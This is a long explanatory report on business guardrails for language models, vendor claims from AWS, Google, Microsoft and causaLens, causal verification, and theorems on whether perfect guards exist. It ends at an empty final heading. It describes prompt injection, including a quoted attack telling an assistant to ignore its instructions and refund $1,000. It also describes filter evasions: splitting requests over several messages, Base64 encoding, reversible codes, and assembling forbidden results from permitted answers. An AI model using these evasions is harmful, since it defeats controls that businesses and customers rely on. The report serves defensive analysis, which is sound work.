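# Guardrails and Causal Methods for Governing Business Use of Foundation Models: Claims and Evidence

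## How businesses check what a language model does

A foundation model, such as the language model behind a company chatbot, is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. A language model writes by predicting likely text, which can conflict with company policy or the law. Businesses therefore add guardrails, which are controls outside the model that inspect its inputs, outputs or actions and can flag, change or block them. Some businesses also use causal methods, which estimate how changing one thing would affect another.

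In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting AI systems while they run, and found that fifteen rest on technology that a major provider already has in commercial use. The rating covers availability, not whether a mechanism is complete or withstands attack.

A small Canadian case illustrates the kind of error that businesses want to prevent. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The policy on the airline's web page did not allow claims after the trip, and Air Canada refused the refund. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its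 chatbot. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case is not evidence for or against any guardrail, though Moffatt's question is a realistic example.

### One refund question, layer by layer

Suppose an airline's refund assistant runs on a language model. A customer writes that they flew to a grandmother's funeral last week and asks whether they can still get the bereavement fare. This assistant has every common layer of control, though many real assistants have fewer. *Guardrail Types*, part of the manual for NVIDIA's guardrail software, lists checks on the user's input, retrieved documents, the course of the conversation, tool calls and the output. It notes that input and output checks are the most common.

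The message first reaches an input filter. The simplest kind compares the message with a list of banned terms, or with a template for something like a card number, and blocks it if there is a match. This filter gives the same result every time, but a reworded message can get past it. Another kind uses a classifier trained on labelled examples to give each message a score, and the company chooses the score at which to block. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter that uses a guard model, which is a model trained to classify text as allowed or forbidden. The filter blocks any message with a harm score of 0.50 or more. In a tiered version, the filter immediately blocks messages that score 0.90 or more and passes those below 0.30 to the language model without further review. For messages that score in between, the guard model also scores the language model's reply.

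A company can also have a second language model judge the message, using a written instruction about what to look for. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* combines these methods. In its example, an attacker tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. Two small language models, a moderation service and a set of fixed rules all check that message before any refund function can run. The grieving customer's question should pass all of these checks.

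Next the system searches the company's documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt. A retrieval check can drop passages by a fixed rule, such as one based on source or date, or by a classifier's score. Later layers may rely on the same passages, so a mistake here can affect them too. The model then drafts its answer. Suppose it repeats the Air Canada error and tells the customer to apply within 90 days. The draft is polite, on topic and harmless, so a filter for harmful content is unlikely to stop it.

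Businesses can use a grounding check to test whether the documents supplied to a model support its answer. *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, describes a check that scores each answer separately for grounding and relevance. Suppose the source text names London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan, and the user asks about Japan. "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score, while "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but gets a low relevance score. If both thresholds are set at 0.7, the check blocks any answer with either score below 0.7.

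This test compares the answer with the retrieved source without checking whether the source is correct. The refund draft should therefore fail if the system retrieved the current policy, but could well pass if it retrieved an outdated page that allowed late claims. Tagging text as a grounding source also affects security, because AWS by default exempts that text from its other filters, including the one for prompt attacks. A company worried about indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads) has to tag the text for both kinds of check.

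A logic-based check translates the answer into formal logic and tests it against company rules written in the same form. AWS's *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks* demonstrates an early version with an airline policy that requires customers to correct a misspelt name by email. The check marked an answer invalid because it allowed the correction at the airport. A language model does the translation, so the result depends on the translation as well as the logic. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the check reports findings and leaves the blocking to the company's own software, and a valid result covers only what the policy's variables capture. The check could catch the refund error if the formal policy had a variable for whether the customer had already flown.

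The output filter applies the same methods as the input filter to the finished answer. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the system responds to a violation at this stage by either replacing the whole answer with a prepared message or masking the sensitive part, such as a passport number. By default, OpenAI's software for building agents runs guardrails at the same time as the agent. This reduces delay, but a business using it has to make sure that the agent doesn't issue a refund before the check finishes.

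Suppose the customer now asks for a refund and the model proposes $650. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) distinguishes content filters, which work between the model and the user, from controls on actions, which work between the model's proposals and the business systems that would carry them out. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway that intercepts each of an agent's requests and checks it against formal rules before the agent can reach a tool. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* lets only a user named John issue refunds, up to a limit. The rule engine blocks a request if no rule permits it, or if any rule prohibits it, even when another rule permits it.

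Formal rules like these give the same decision on the same facts, but they are applied as written, even when the wording doesn't match the intent. AWS states its requirement as refunds of "$500 or less", but the accompanying code permits only amounts below 500, so the engine refuses a refund of exactly $500. The proposed $650 refund is over the limit either way, and the airline could send it to an employee, as OpenAI recommends for large refunds.

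Finally, a log records what happened. Oracle's *Why Trustworthy Enterprise AI Needs Runtime Governance* describes a detailed log that shows who asked, which agent acted, who owns the system, which versions of the model, prompt and policy were running, which documents the system retrieved, what action the model proposed, and whether the controls allowed it. An investigator could use that record to tell a retrieval mistake from a model mistake, which a chat transcript would seldom make possible.

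### What turns these controls into governance

IBM's *How to use foundation models and trusted governance* defines AI governance as directing, managing and monitoring an organisation's AI activities, including the documentation that auditors need. In practice, a business needs a written policy, a person accountable for it, and a record, in addition to any software filter.

Reviewers can compare the code with the written policy. Readers can spot the $500 mistake only because AWS printed the requirement next to the rule. The Air Canada ruling held the company liable to its customer in that dispute. Someone within a business still has to be responsible for choices such as the 0.7 threshold, and for the customers it wrongly turns away.

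The record has to include versions because the controls change. AWS periodically and automatically updates the models that power its filters, and advises customers to keep testing. An airline that has not changed its settings since March may therefore have a different filter in June. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, extend the record to the whole chain from source data through retrieval, recommendation and decision to the action and its effect.

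### Causal ideas in one loan application

Guardrails judge a particular text or action. Causal methods address a different sort of question, about what would follow from a change. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A lender computes

score = salary + 5 × bank balance − 225,000

and grants the loan if the score reaches zero. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores −25,000, and the lender refuses.

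Applicants with higher salaries tend to have larger account balances. The lender can use this correlation to estimate one figure from the other, but it does not show what happens when someone changes one of them. Such a change, made from outside, is called an intervention. Paying $5,000 into an applicant's account does not change their salary, but raising their salary may well increase the balance.

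A structural causal model is a set of variables and equations stating which variables produce which. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains, a causal model yields predictions about interventions and about counterfactual claims. In the loan example people save 30% of their salary, so

balance = 0.3 × salary + U

where U stands for everything else that affects this person's balance. To model an intervention on the balance, one deletes this equation and writes in the new figure. An intervention on the salary leaves the equation in force, so the balance moves too.

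A counterfactual states what would have happened in a particular case had one thing been different, such as whether this applicant would have got the loan on a salary of $85,000. To calculate it, we first use the facts of the case to find U, which is 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. We then set the salary to $85,000 and recompute the balance as 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000. The new score is 85,000 + 140,000 − 225,000 = 0, which just reaches the threshold. Someone who ignored the savings equation and held the balance at $25,000 would have told the applicant that they needed a salary of $100,000.

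The answer depends on the accuracy of the equations. If people saved 10% of their salary instead, the same rise would lift the balance to just $26,000 and leave the score at −10,000. Records of past applicants generally cannot show which equations are right on their own, because different causal models can fit the same records. Karimi and colleagues assume that the equations are known and that no hidden factor affects several variables at once. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) addresses the more realistic case where the true model is unknown.

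In business AI, people use the word "causal" for three activities that need separate evidence. The first is modelling the business itself, such as how refund rules affect complaints and repeat bookings. The second, causal attribution, estimates how much one part of an input caused a model's output, usually by removing that part and measuring the change. The third is the counterfactual test for bias, in which a tester changes a detail such as an applicant's name and compares the decisions.

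In the loan example, if a tester changes the salary on the form to $85,000 and leaves the balance alone, the score is −15,000 and the lender refuses. If the applicant really receives that salary and saves as assumed in the model, the lender approves. Editing the form shows how the lender's formula responds to its inputs, which is what attribution and simple bias tests measure. Predicting the effect of a real pay rise also requires a correct account of how people save.

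### Counting errors

A guardrail can fail in two directions. A miss is a forbidden or wrong output that it lets through; in logic-based checking, that means a wrong approval. A false block is a permitted or correct output that it stops or declines to approve. Suppose the refund assistant produces 1,000 answers, of which 50 break the airline's policy (the figures are invented):

| | Guardrail blocks | Guardrail lets through |
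|---|---|---|
| Forbidden or wrong answers (50) | 45 correct blocks | 5 misses |
| Permitted answers (950) | 95 false blocks | 855 correct passes |

Recall is the share of forbidden answers that the guardrail blocks, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. The false-block rate is the share of acceptable answers that it blocks, here 95 out of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of blocked answers that were forbidden, here 45 out of 140, or about 32%, so roughly two of every three blocks withheld an acceptable answer from a customer. Overall accuracy is misleading here because the guardrail is right 90% of the time, while one that never blocked anything would be right 95% of the time.

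Precision also depends on how common violations are in the test. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) tested a guard model on several sets of labelled examples. The text set for toxicity has 446 violations among 6,007 items, and the one for sexism has 503 among 1,025. The same guard, with the 90% recall and 10% false-block rate in the table, would have a precision of about 42% on the first set and 90% on the second. Precision on a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision at a refund desk where violations are rare.

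Lowering the blocking threshold on a harm score usually reduces misses (harmful content let through) but adds false blocks (harmless content stopped). Lowering the threshold on a grounding score usually has the opposite effect, because a high grounding score means the answer is well supported.

Papers also differ on which outcome they call "positive". Avinash and colleagues count a violation as positive, so a false positive is a harmless item marked as a violation. If a paper instead counts an approved answer as positive, a false positive is a wrong approval, which is the more dangerous mistake in most businesses. The meanings of recall and precision also depend on this choice. Readers have to check which convention each paper uses before comparing figures. The terms "miss" and "false block" avoid the problem.

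### When a test finds no failures

Sometimes a test turns up no failures at all. The true failure rate may still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how far above. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n for large n

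If a model completes 100 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3%. After 300 such trials, the limit falls to about 1%. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Only trials in which the failure could have occurred count toward n. If 1,000 test conversations include 50 forbidden requests and the guardrail catches them all, n is 50 and the upper limit on its miss rate is about 5.8%. The trials must also be independent and resemble the cases the system will meet. Three hundred rewordings of one bereavement question are not 300 independent trials, and an attacker searching for a weak point does not choose questions at random. If the vendor replaces the model behind a filter, trials without failures on the old version do not bound the failure rate of the new one.

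## What vendors promise

Product documents are good evidence of what a vendor claims and poor evidence of what the product achieves. They are still worth reading closely, because the wording determines what a tester would have to check. Promises about guardrails and causal tools are of four kinds:

- A measured detection rate is the share of some set of cases that a check judges correctly. A tester can refute it by running the check on the same cases and getting a lower share. If the vendor doesn't identify the cases, nobody can repeat the test.
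- A proof relative to stated rules establishes that nothing the check approves can break the rules as written. A single approved case that breaks them refutes it. A bad outcome that the rules allow does not.
- An account of causes names the facts that produced a decision. It is false if changing those facts would have left the decision as it was.
- An audit record lets someone reconstruct a decision afterwards. The promise fails if a decision has no entry, or if the entry doesn't match what happened.

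A product page often makes several of these promises together, and a reader can easily assume that the certainty of one part applies to the whole product.

### Amazon's "up to 99%"

When AWS previewed its logic-based check in December 2024, it offered "verifiable proof" that a model's response is accurate (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)*, 2024). For the full release, AWS instead advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance" in detecting hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). The launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), repeated the 99% figure. Neither 2025 post names a test set, though Amazon's researchers have separately published experiments on logic-based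 checks.

It is also unclear what AWS counted. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 900 correct and 100 wrong. If 99% is the share of correct answers that the check approves, it approves 891 of the 900, but it could also approve any number of the wrong ones. On this reading, a check that approved everything would score 100%. If 99% is instead the share of all verdicts that are right, as "verification accuracy" suggests, the check makes ten mistakes, and all ten could be wrong approvals. An airline would most want to know the number of wrong approvals, which neither reading gives. The words "up to" weaken the claim further, since a score of 99% on one favourable test set would make it true whatever the check scored elsewhere.

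AWS's *prove it part 1* makes this case for automated reasoning: "There is no confidence interval. The proof either exists or it does not." That claim is compatible with a percentage if the two concern different steps. Language models write the formal rules from the company's document and translate each answer into logic, and only the logical test that follows is a proof. The launch post shows users setting a confidence threshold for that translation, which would have no purpose if the translation were certain.

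The promise of "provable assurance" is therefore defensible for the logic but too strong for the product as a whole, since one hallucination that the check marks valid would refute it. A mistranslated answer wouldn't refute a promise limited to the logic, but the customer would still get the wrong refund advice.

AWS's claims vary between announcements. In June 2026, AWS repeated the 99% figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) and offered "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing", although such a figure normally comes from testing a sample of answers. A week later, in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), AWS acknowledged that the quality of the results depends on how well a customer has defined the policy. The same update added a tool that works out which changes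 would make a policy pass the customer's own tests. Once the tool has been used this way, passing those tests is no longer independent evidence that the policy is right, so the customer needs new tests.

### What the user guide excludes

AWS claims much less in its user guide than in its announcements. The check does not protect against prompt injection, because it validates whatever text it receives, including text an attacker has manipulated. It cannot detect off-topic answers, because it ignores anything unrelated to the policy. It works only in US English, so an airline that also serves customers in French would need something else for them. AWS recommends using its other filters alongside the check. The check also runs in "detect mode only", so it does not itself block an answer that it correctly finds "invalid".

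The exclusion with the widest consequences is that the check ignores anything the policy has no variable for. The guide's example is the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". A school's formal policy might have a variable for whether the student has a doctor's note and a rule that a note permits late work. If it has no variable for whether the note is genuine, the check may apply the rule correctly and still find the statement valid.

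Adding a variable for whether the note is genuine would fix this example, because the student admits that the note is fake, but few students would do so. The check compares what the text states with the rules and has no access to the note. A refund assistant would have the same difficulty with a customer who falsely claims a bereavement.

The guide also advises customers to supply well-structured documents with clear rules, because nested conditions and contradictions may not translate cleanly. HKU SPACE's *build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), a repost of an AWS blog post, adds that the method cannot handle ambiguous situations and does not suit decisions that need human judgement. The post claims mathematical certainty only for defined rules "under given assumptions". A policy of refunding customers "in exceptional circumstances"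 would have to be made more exact before the check could use it.

### Proofs about what an agent may do

AWS's newest promise is to control what agents do. AWS Greenlight, which became available in preview in December 2026, checks each request an agent makes to a tool against approved rules and blocks violations. The translation problem is smaller for actions because a request to a refund tool, for example, already has a name, fields and values, so no language model has to interpret a paragraph before the rules can apply. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that a language model drafts the rules from company documents and past activity. Automated reasoning then looks for conflicts between rules and for ways the agent could reach resources it should not. Before approving a change, staff can see which recorded requests it would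 have blocked. The controls run outside the agent's software, so the agent cannot edit them.

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, defended the need for such proofs by calculating that an agent with an error rate of 0.1% per step would succeed about 35% of the time over 1,000 steps, according to *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026). The figure is closer to 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) if errors are independent and any one of them spoils the task. By the same arithmetic, a check that is right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of getting 100 verdicts in a row right.

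Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reported AWS's claim that automated reasoning proves or disproves statements with 100% certainty, and that companies therefore need to test each rule only once. The claim is reasonable for checking whether the rules, as written, permit a forbidden sequence of requests. Companies still need to test whether the rules match what they want and whether the connected tools behave as described.

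Frank Dickson, an analyst at Dickson Research, discussed these assumptions in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade report. The analysis assumes that each tool truthfully reports what it did, so the proof does not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another spelling. The permission check applies to the gateway that the customer names and does not confirm that the agent cannot use another. Dickson said that mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right. To refute the promise itself, a tester would need a request that passed through the named gateway and broke an approved rule.

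### How causaLens checks a decision

causaLens sells AI agents for regulated industries and uses the word "causal" for a check on their decisions. causaLens' *Agentic AI reliability* describes a "causal verification" module as a preview of what the company is building, and reports no test of it. (Causely, another vendor of causal software, has published a benchmark.) Applied to the refund assistant, the module would work like this:

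1. The agent makes a structured claim instead of explaining itself in a paragraph. It lists the facts it found, the company rule that they trigger and the resulting decision. Here the facts are that the customer has already travelled and that the deceased was a grandmother. The rule bars bereavement refunds after travel, and the decision is to refuse.
2. The company locks any fact that its own systems can compute. The airline's booking system can establish whether the customer has flown, so ordinary code writes that value and the agent cannot change it. The family relationship comes from the customer's message, so the agent supplies it.
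3. A verifier, which is plain code with no AI model in it, applies the company's rules to the listed facts. If the agent had decided to approve the refund, the verifier would block the decision, return the exact errors and make the agent try again.
4. The agent also has to state what would have changed the outcome, for instance that the customer had not yet flown. The verifier changes that value and reruns the rules to see whether the decision flips. It rejects impossible values, such as a risk tier of "banana".

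A language model then judges matters that rules cannot settle, such as whether the agent's research was thorough.

The replay would catch an agent that contradicts its own findings, a failure that a fluent explanation can hide. It establishes consistency with the written rules, so if the airline's programmers had mistakenly coded a 90-day window for claims after travel, the verifier would confirm the same wrong answer that Jake Moffatt received. causaLens itself cautions that where the agent gathered a fact, verification "does not prove that fact is true", and adds that anyone who sells more than that is overclaiming.

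The retry step may create a further weakness. An agent that receives the exact errors can make its claim consistent either by correcting the decision or by changing a fact it supplied, and both versions could pass. causaLens would keep every retry in the record, so a reviewer could look for facts that changed between attempts, but the verifier cannot independently check which version is true.

The module is causal in a narrow sense. The company's rules act like the equations of a structural causal model, with the facts as inputs and the decision as output. Changing one fact and rerunning the rules gives a counterfactual about those rules. This counterfactual is unusually reliable because the company wrote the rules and doesn't have to infer them from data.

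Two other causal questions remain open. The first is why the agent proposed what it did. It might settle on a refusal for some other reason and then find facts and a rule that fit. To investigate that, a tester would have to change what the agent saw and check whether its proposal changed. The second is what would happen if the customer's circumstances changed. A verifier that changes one fact and holds the others fixed may give the wrong answer, just as editing the salary on the loan form gave the wrong answer about a real pay rise.

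### Google and Microsoft

Google Cloud advertises *Model Armor* as offering "comprehensive protections" against prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data and harmful content, but its technical documentation describes narrower coverage. According to the *Model Armor overview*, the service inspects each prompt and response separately and keeps no history of the conversation, so an attacker could spread a forbidden request over several messages that each look harmless. The service also does not decode text in formats such as Base64, which rewrites data as letters, digits and symbols. It does not screen images embedded in files, and it scans only the first 256 web links in a text.

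Customers choose how confident Google's filter must be before it flags something. Google describes the risk of false positives (harmless content that gets flagged) as "very low" at the "high" setting and as high at "low and above". It gives no percentages, so a tester could measure the false positive rate but could not show that it contradicts the claim. For prompt injection, Google suggests starting at the high or medium setting to limit false blocks, and considers the most sensitive setting only "potentially suitable" where misses matter most.

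Microsoft's product page for Foundry Safety offers to "ensure outputs are reliable, accurate, and grounded in data". *Groundedness detection*, Microsoft's documentation for the grounding check behind that offer, describes the check as reducing the risk of false output. The check supports only English, and the documentation tells customers to keep their sources accurate and current. Neither page gives an error rate, and the product page advises customers to do their own testing.

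In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the current interest rate, and the model answers 5%. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%". The optional correction feature changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%", without the date. If the rate has changed since July 2024, the corrected answer is also wrong, even though it matches the source.

NVIDIA's guide to guardrail types and IBM's guide to governance describe where a company can place checks and what documentation auditors need. Claims like these are about features, so they would be false if a feature were missing, but they don't cover how often a check makes mistakes.

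### Promises of an audit record

HKU SPACE's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, another repost from AWS, promises "provably correct, auditable results". Correctness and auditability need separate evidence, because a system can keep complete records of wrong decisions or make correct ones without recording them.

causaLens promises a record of the facts and their origins, the rule applied, the counterfactuals tested and every retry. A reviewer could test this by picking decisions from the company's payment system, finding the entry for each and rerunning the rules. A payment without an entry, or a rerun with a different result, would refute the promise. With Google's service, the record depends on the customer's settings. Model Armor has a mode that inspects text without blocking it, which Google recommends for compliance audits among other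 uses, but the mode yields nothing useful unless the customer has switched on logging.

Some customers want a record of their agents' decisions as much as control over the agents. LoanLogics, which sells mortgage-auditing technology, plans to use Greenlight to record why its agents made each decision, Pogorelec reported. Delta Air Lines plans to verify that its agents follow airline policy. AWS goes beyond plans in the launch post for its logic-based check. It credits a system for managing power cuts, developed with the consultancy PwC, with faster responses and improved accuracy, but gives no measurements.

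| Product and claim | Scope | Stated exclusions or assumptions | Test published with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS logic-based check: "up to 99% accuracy", "provable assurance" | Statements that the policy's variables capture | Prompt injection, off-topic answers, languages other than US English; reports without blocking | Figure given, no test set named |
| AWS Greenlight: agents cannot break approved rules | Tool requests through the named gateway | Untruthful tools, other gateways, rules that are consistent but wrong | None in the launch reports |
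| causaLens causal verification: decisions follow company rules | Listed facts and coded rules | Truth of facts that the agent gathered | None |
| Google Cloud Model Armor: "comprehensive protections" | Single prompts and responses | Conversation history, encoded text, audio, video | None; error risks in words only |
| Microsoft grounding check: answers match the sources | Summaries and answers in English | Depends on accurate, current sources | None |

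## What can be proved about filters and causal models

AWS and causaLens make their strongest promises about rules that someone has already written in exact form. There is a mathematical reason for that restriction. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) worked out when a filter on a language model's output can catch every violation without blocking anything acceptable. Whether this is possible depends on the policy and on which outputs the model can produce, not on how well the filter is built.

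### Generators, policies and guards

The result rests on a few definitions:

- A generator is a program that takes a prompt and a random seed and produces a finite string of text. It stands for the language model. A generator is "full" if every finite string is a possible output for some prompt and seed.
- A policy is a set of forbidden strings. All other strings are permitted.
- A guard is a program that takes a prompt and an output and always finishes with a verdict, either block or pass. A guard can itself be a language model.

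A sound guard blocks every forbidden output, so it has no misses. A permissive guard passes every permitted output, so it has no false blocks. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a guard that blocks everything is sound and one that passes everything is permissive. An exact guard is both sound and permissive, which is what people usually mean by a perfect guardrail.

A policy is decidable if some program can take any string and, after a finite number of steps, correctly report whether the policy forbids it. The definition puts no limit on how long the program takes.

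By Theorem 1, an exact guard exists for a full generator if and only if a program can decide the policy. Otherwise, every guard misclassifies infinitely many outputs.

Half of the proof is short. If a program can decide the policy, a guard can run that program on each output and block whatever the policy forbids. For the other half, suppose someone has an exact guard. They can use it to decide the policy for any string:

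1. List all pairs of prompt and seed in a fixed order, and run the generator on each pair until one produces the string. The search always ends, because a full generator can produce every string.
2. Give the guard the string together with the prompt that produced it.
3. Read the verdict. An exact guard blocks the string if and only if the policy forbids it.

An exact guard can therefore exist only if the policy is decidable. Decidability sets no limit on how long the search takes, as long as it eventually ends.

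Suppose the policy is undecidable and some guard is wrong on just 50 strings. Adding a table that reverses the guard's verdict on those strings would make it exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. The argument works for any finite number of errors, even if nobody knows which strings they are, so the guard must be wrong on infinitely many strings. These errors are all false blocks if the guard is sound and all misses if it is permissive.

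Using a randomized guard or a generator restricted to permitted text does not get around the theorem either. If the policy is undecidable, every randomized guard, such as a language model that judges the same answer differently on different runs, misjudges some answer at least half the time. A generator that produces only permitted text needs no guard, but if no program can list all the permitted strings, there are infinitely many that it can never produce.

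### Decidable and undecidable policies

A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, because a simple program can read the output once and check whether any of the phrases occurs. The rule can also depend partly on context, for instance by banning one word unless a particular second word follows it. An exact guard for such a rule has no misses or false blocks, but only as measured against the wording of the ban. If an airline bans the phrase "refund within 90 days", the guard correctly passes "you have three months to get your money back".

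A ban on false statements of arithmetic is undecidable, meaning that no program can always determine whether a statement violates it. The statements use addition, multiplication and comparison, and can refer to all whole numbers. A program can check that 2 + 2 = 5 is false, but it cannot check a statement about every whole number by trying them all. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931 implies that no program can list all the true statements of arithmetic and no false ones. A program that could decide the ban could produce that list by going through every statement and printing the true ones, so no program can decide the ban. A narrower ban may be decidable. For example, if the statements use addition but not multiplication, a program can always determine whether they are true.

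The same limit applies to agents that write and run code. Suppose a company forbids any program that would ever issue a refund. For any program P, one can write a second program that first runs P without taking any outside action, then issues a refund if P finishes. A guard that could always determine from the code whether a program would issue a refund could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved no program can do. If the company forbids only programs that issue a refund within their first million steps, a guard can run each program for a million steps and check whether it tries to issue one.

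Amer and colleagues extend the argument to messages that lead a recipient to do harm, but only for a recipient who exactly carries out any program encoded in a message and has unlimited time and memory. They note that this is not a theorem about persuading people.

Most company rules are much simpler than arithmetic. A refund policy written as a few yes-or-no conditions and a fixed limit on the amount is decidable. The theorem therefore does not prevent the logical step in AWS's check from working, but it does not help with the translation that comes before it. A rule against "misleading" answers does not define a set of forbidden strings until someone specifies which answers count as misleading.

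### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 is about how many strings a guard gets wrong, regardless of how often they occur, so a guard could be wrong on infinitely many strings that no customer will ever see. Suppose more than 99% of a refund assistant's replies come from a set of 10,000 answers. A guard that has the correct verdict for each of those answers and blocks everything else lets no violations through and wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of replies. Amer and colleagues show that a guard of this kind exists for any policy, any pattern of use and any target rate of false blocks above zero. Someone still has to find the correct verdicts. If the policy is undecidable, no single program can find them for every possible set of answers, though an airline's staff could review a particular list.

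A low average error gives little protection against an attacker, who looks for the strings that the guard gets wrong. Let α be the share of conversations that come from attackers, σ the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the smallest loss that such an output causes. Then

expected loss per conversation ≥ α × σ × λ

As an invented example, if one conversation in 1,000 comes from an attacker, half the attacks succeed and each success costs at least $650, the expected loss is at least $0.325 per conversation, or $32,500 over 100,000 conversations. This bound is the product of the attack rate, the success rate and the minimum loss per success, so it doesn't depend on average error in ordinary use. It also holds for decidable policies.

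Real chatbots also have a maximum answer length, so they can produce only finitely many answers. They are therefore not full generators, and Theorem 1 does not apply to them. Each has an exact guard in principle, because a finite table could list the correct verdict for every possible answer. Nobody could compile that table by checking every answer, since there are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters made from 26 letters and a space. For an undecidable policy, the theorem rules out a single program that produces a correct guard for any length limit it is given. It doesn't show that a particular chatbot lacks an exact guard, or that its guard would need a lot of computation.

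Other research considers how much computation a filter needs. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) show that, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, an efficient filter for harmful prompts may not exist even where an exact one does. This is closer to the situation of a business whose filter must respond while a customer waits.

A length limit is also less helpful if the user can decode the answer. *Position: Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship Necessitate New Approaches* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that censorship of short outputs can fail when a user has the model write in a code that the user can reverse. The paper also describes attacks that assemble a forbidden result from several permitted answers. Both methods exploit a policy that is applied to each string separately, without regard to what the recipient can do with it. Google's Model Armor has related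 gaps, since it does not decode Base64 text or retain earlier messages.

Another result from Amer and colleagues may matter more to an auditor than Theorem 1. If a full generator has infinitely many forbidden outputs, no program can take the code of an arbitrary guard and always determine whether that guard is sound. This holds even for a simple ban on phrases. Someone can still prove that a particular guard is sound, but no general-purpose tool can certify every guard that a vendor might submit.

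### Why controlling actions is easier

A guard has to judge a text before anyone uses it, while a monitor watches a program as it runs and can stop each action before it happens. An exact monitor stops every forbidden sequence of actions and never interrupts a permitted one. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if a program can decide which sequences of actions are forbidden.

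That condition is often easy to meet. A monitor can enforce a ban on refunds by blocking any refund the agent requests. It doesn't need to predict from the agent's code whether the agent will ever request one, which no guard can do in every case. A rule about a whole sequence of actions can also be decidable. For example, a monitor can add up the refunds an agent has issued today and block any that would take the total above $2,000.

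The proof assumes that someone has listed the harmful actions and that the monitor sees every action and can stop it. The guarantees for AWS's agent gateways depend on the same assumptions, including that the agent has no other route to the payment system.

The advantage disappears when the harm lies in what the agent writes. Sending an email is an ordinary action, and whether the email breaks the rules depends on its text. A monitor that must block emails containing false statements of arithmetic has to solve the same undecidable problem as a guard. If the harm comes from a later action by the recipient, such as a bank transfer, a business may be able to monitor that action instead.

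### A broader claim about adversarial prompts

In June 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. This claim is much broader than Theorem 1 because it does not depend on the policy. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts a version of Gödel's theorem about the length of computer programs.

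For any number n, infinitely many forbidden prompts can be printed only by programs longer than n, because there are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of length n or less. When n is large, however, a checker can never verify this for any particular prompt. If it could, a search program could go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found a verified case, then print that prompt. Storing n takes only about log₂ n bits, so the search program would be much shorter than n. This contradicts the verified statement that only programs longer than n can print the prompt.

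Vassilev's argument limits what can be proved about how short a program that produces a given prompt can be. A guardrail has to determine whether the prompt is forbidden, which is a different question. For example, a policy might forbid any prompt containing the word "bomb". Infinitely many prompts contain it, so the argument applies, and no checker can verify certain facts about the programs that output them. Yet a one-line filter blocks all these prompts. The search in the proof also goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, so it assumes a program that can list them.

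Vassilev also extends the result to prompts that fit within a model's finite context window. But only finitely many prompts fit, so an exact filter exists in principle, as it does for answers of limited length. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to verify this statement as support for the theorem, but a reliable checker should not verify a false statement.

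The proof therefore does not establish that every guardrail can be bypassed by some prompt. That may well be true of guardrails that have to interpret meaning, but the evidence for it is the record of successful attacks. That record is enough to support NIST's recommendation that companies keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against what they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly.

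### When aims conflict

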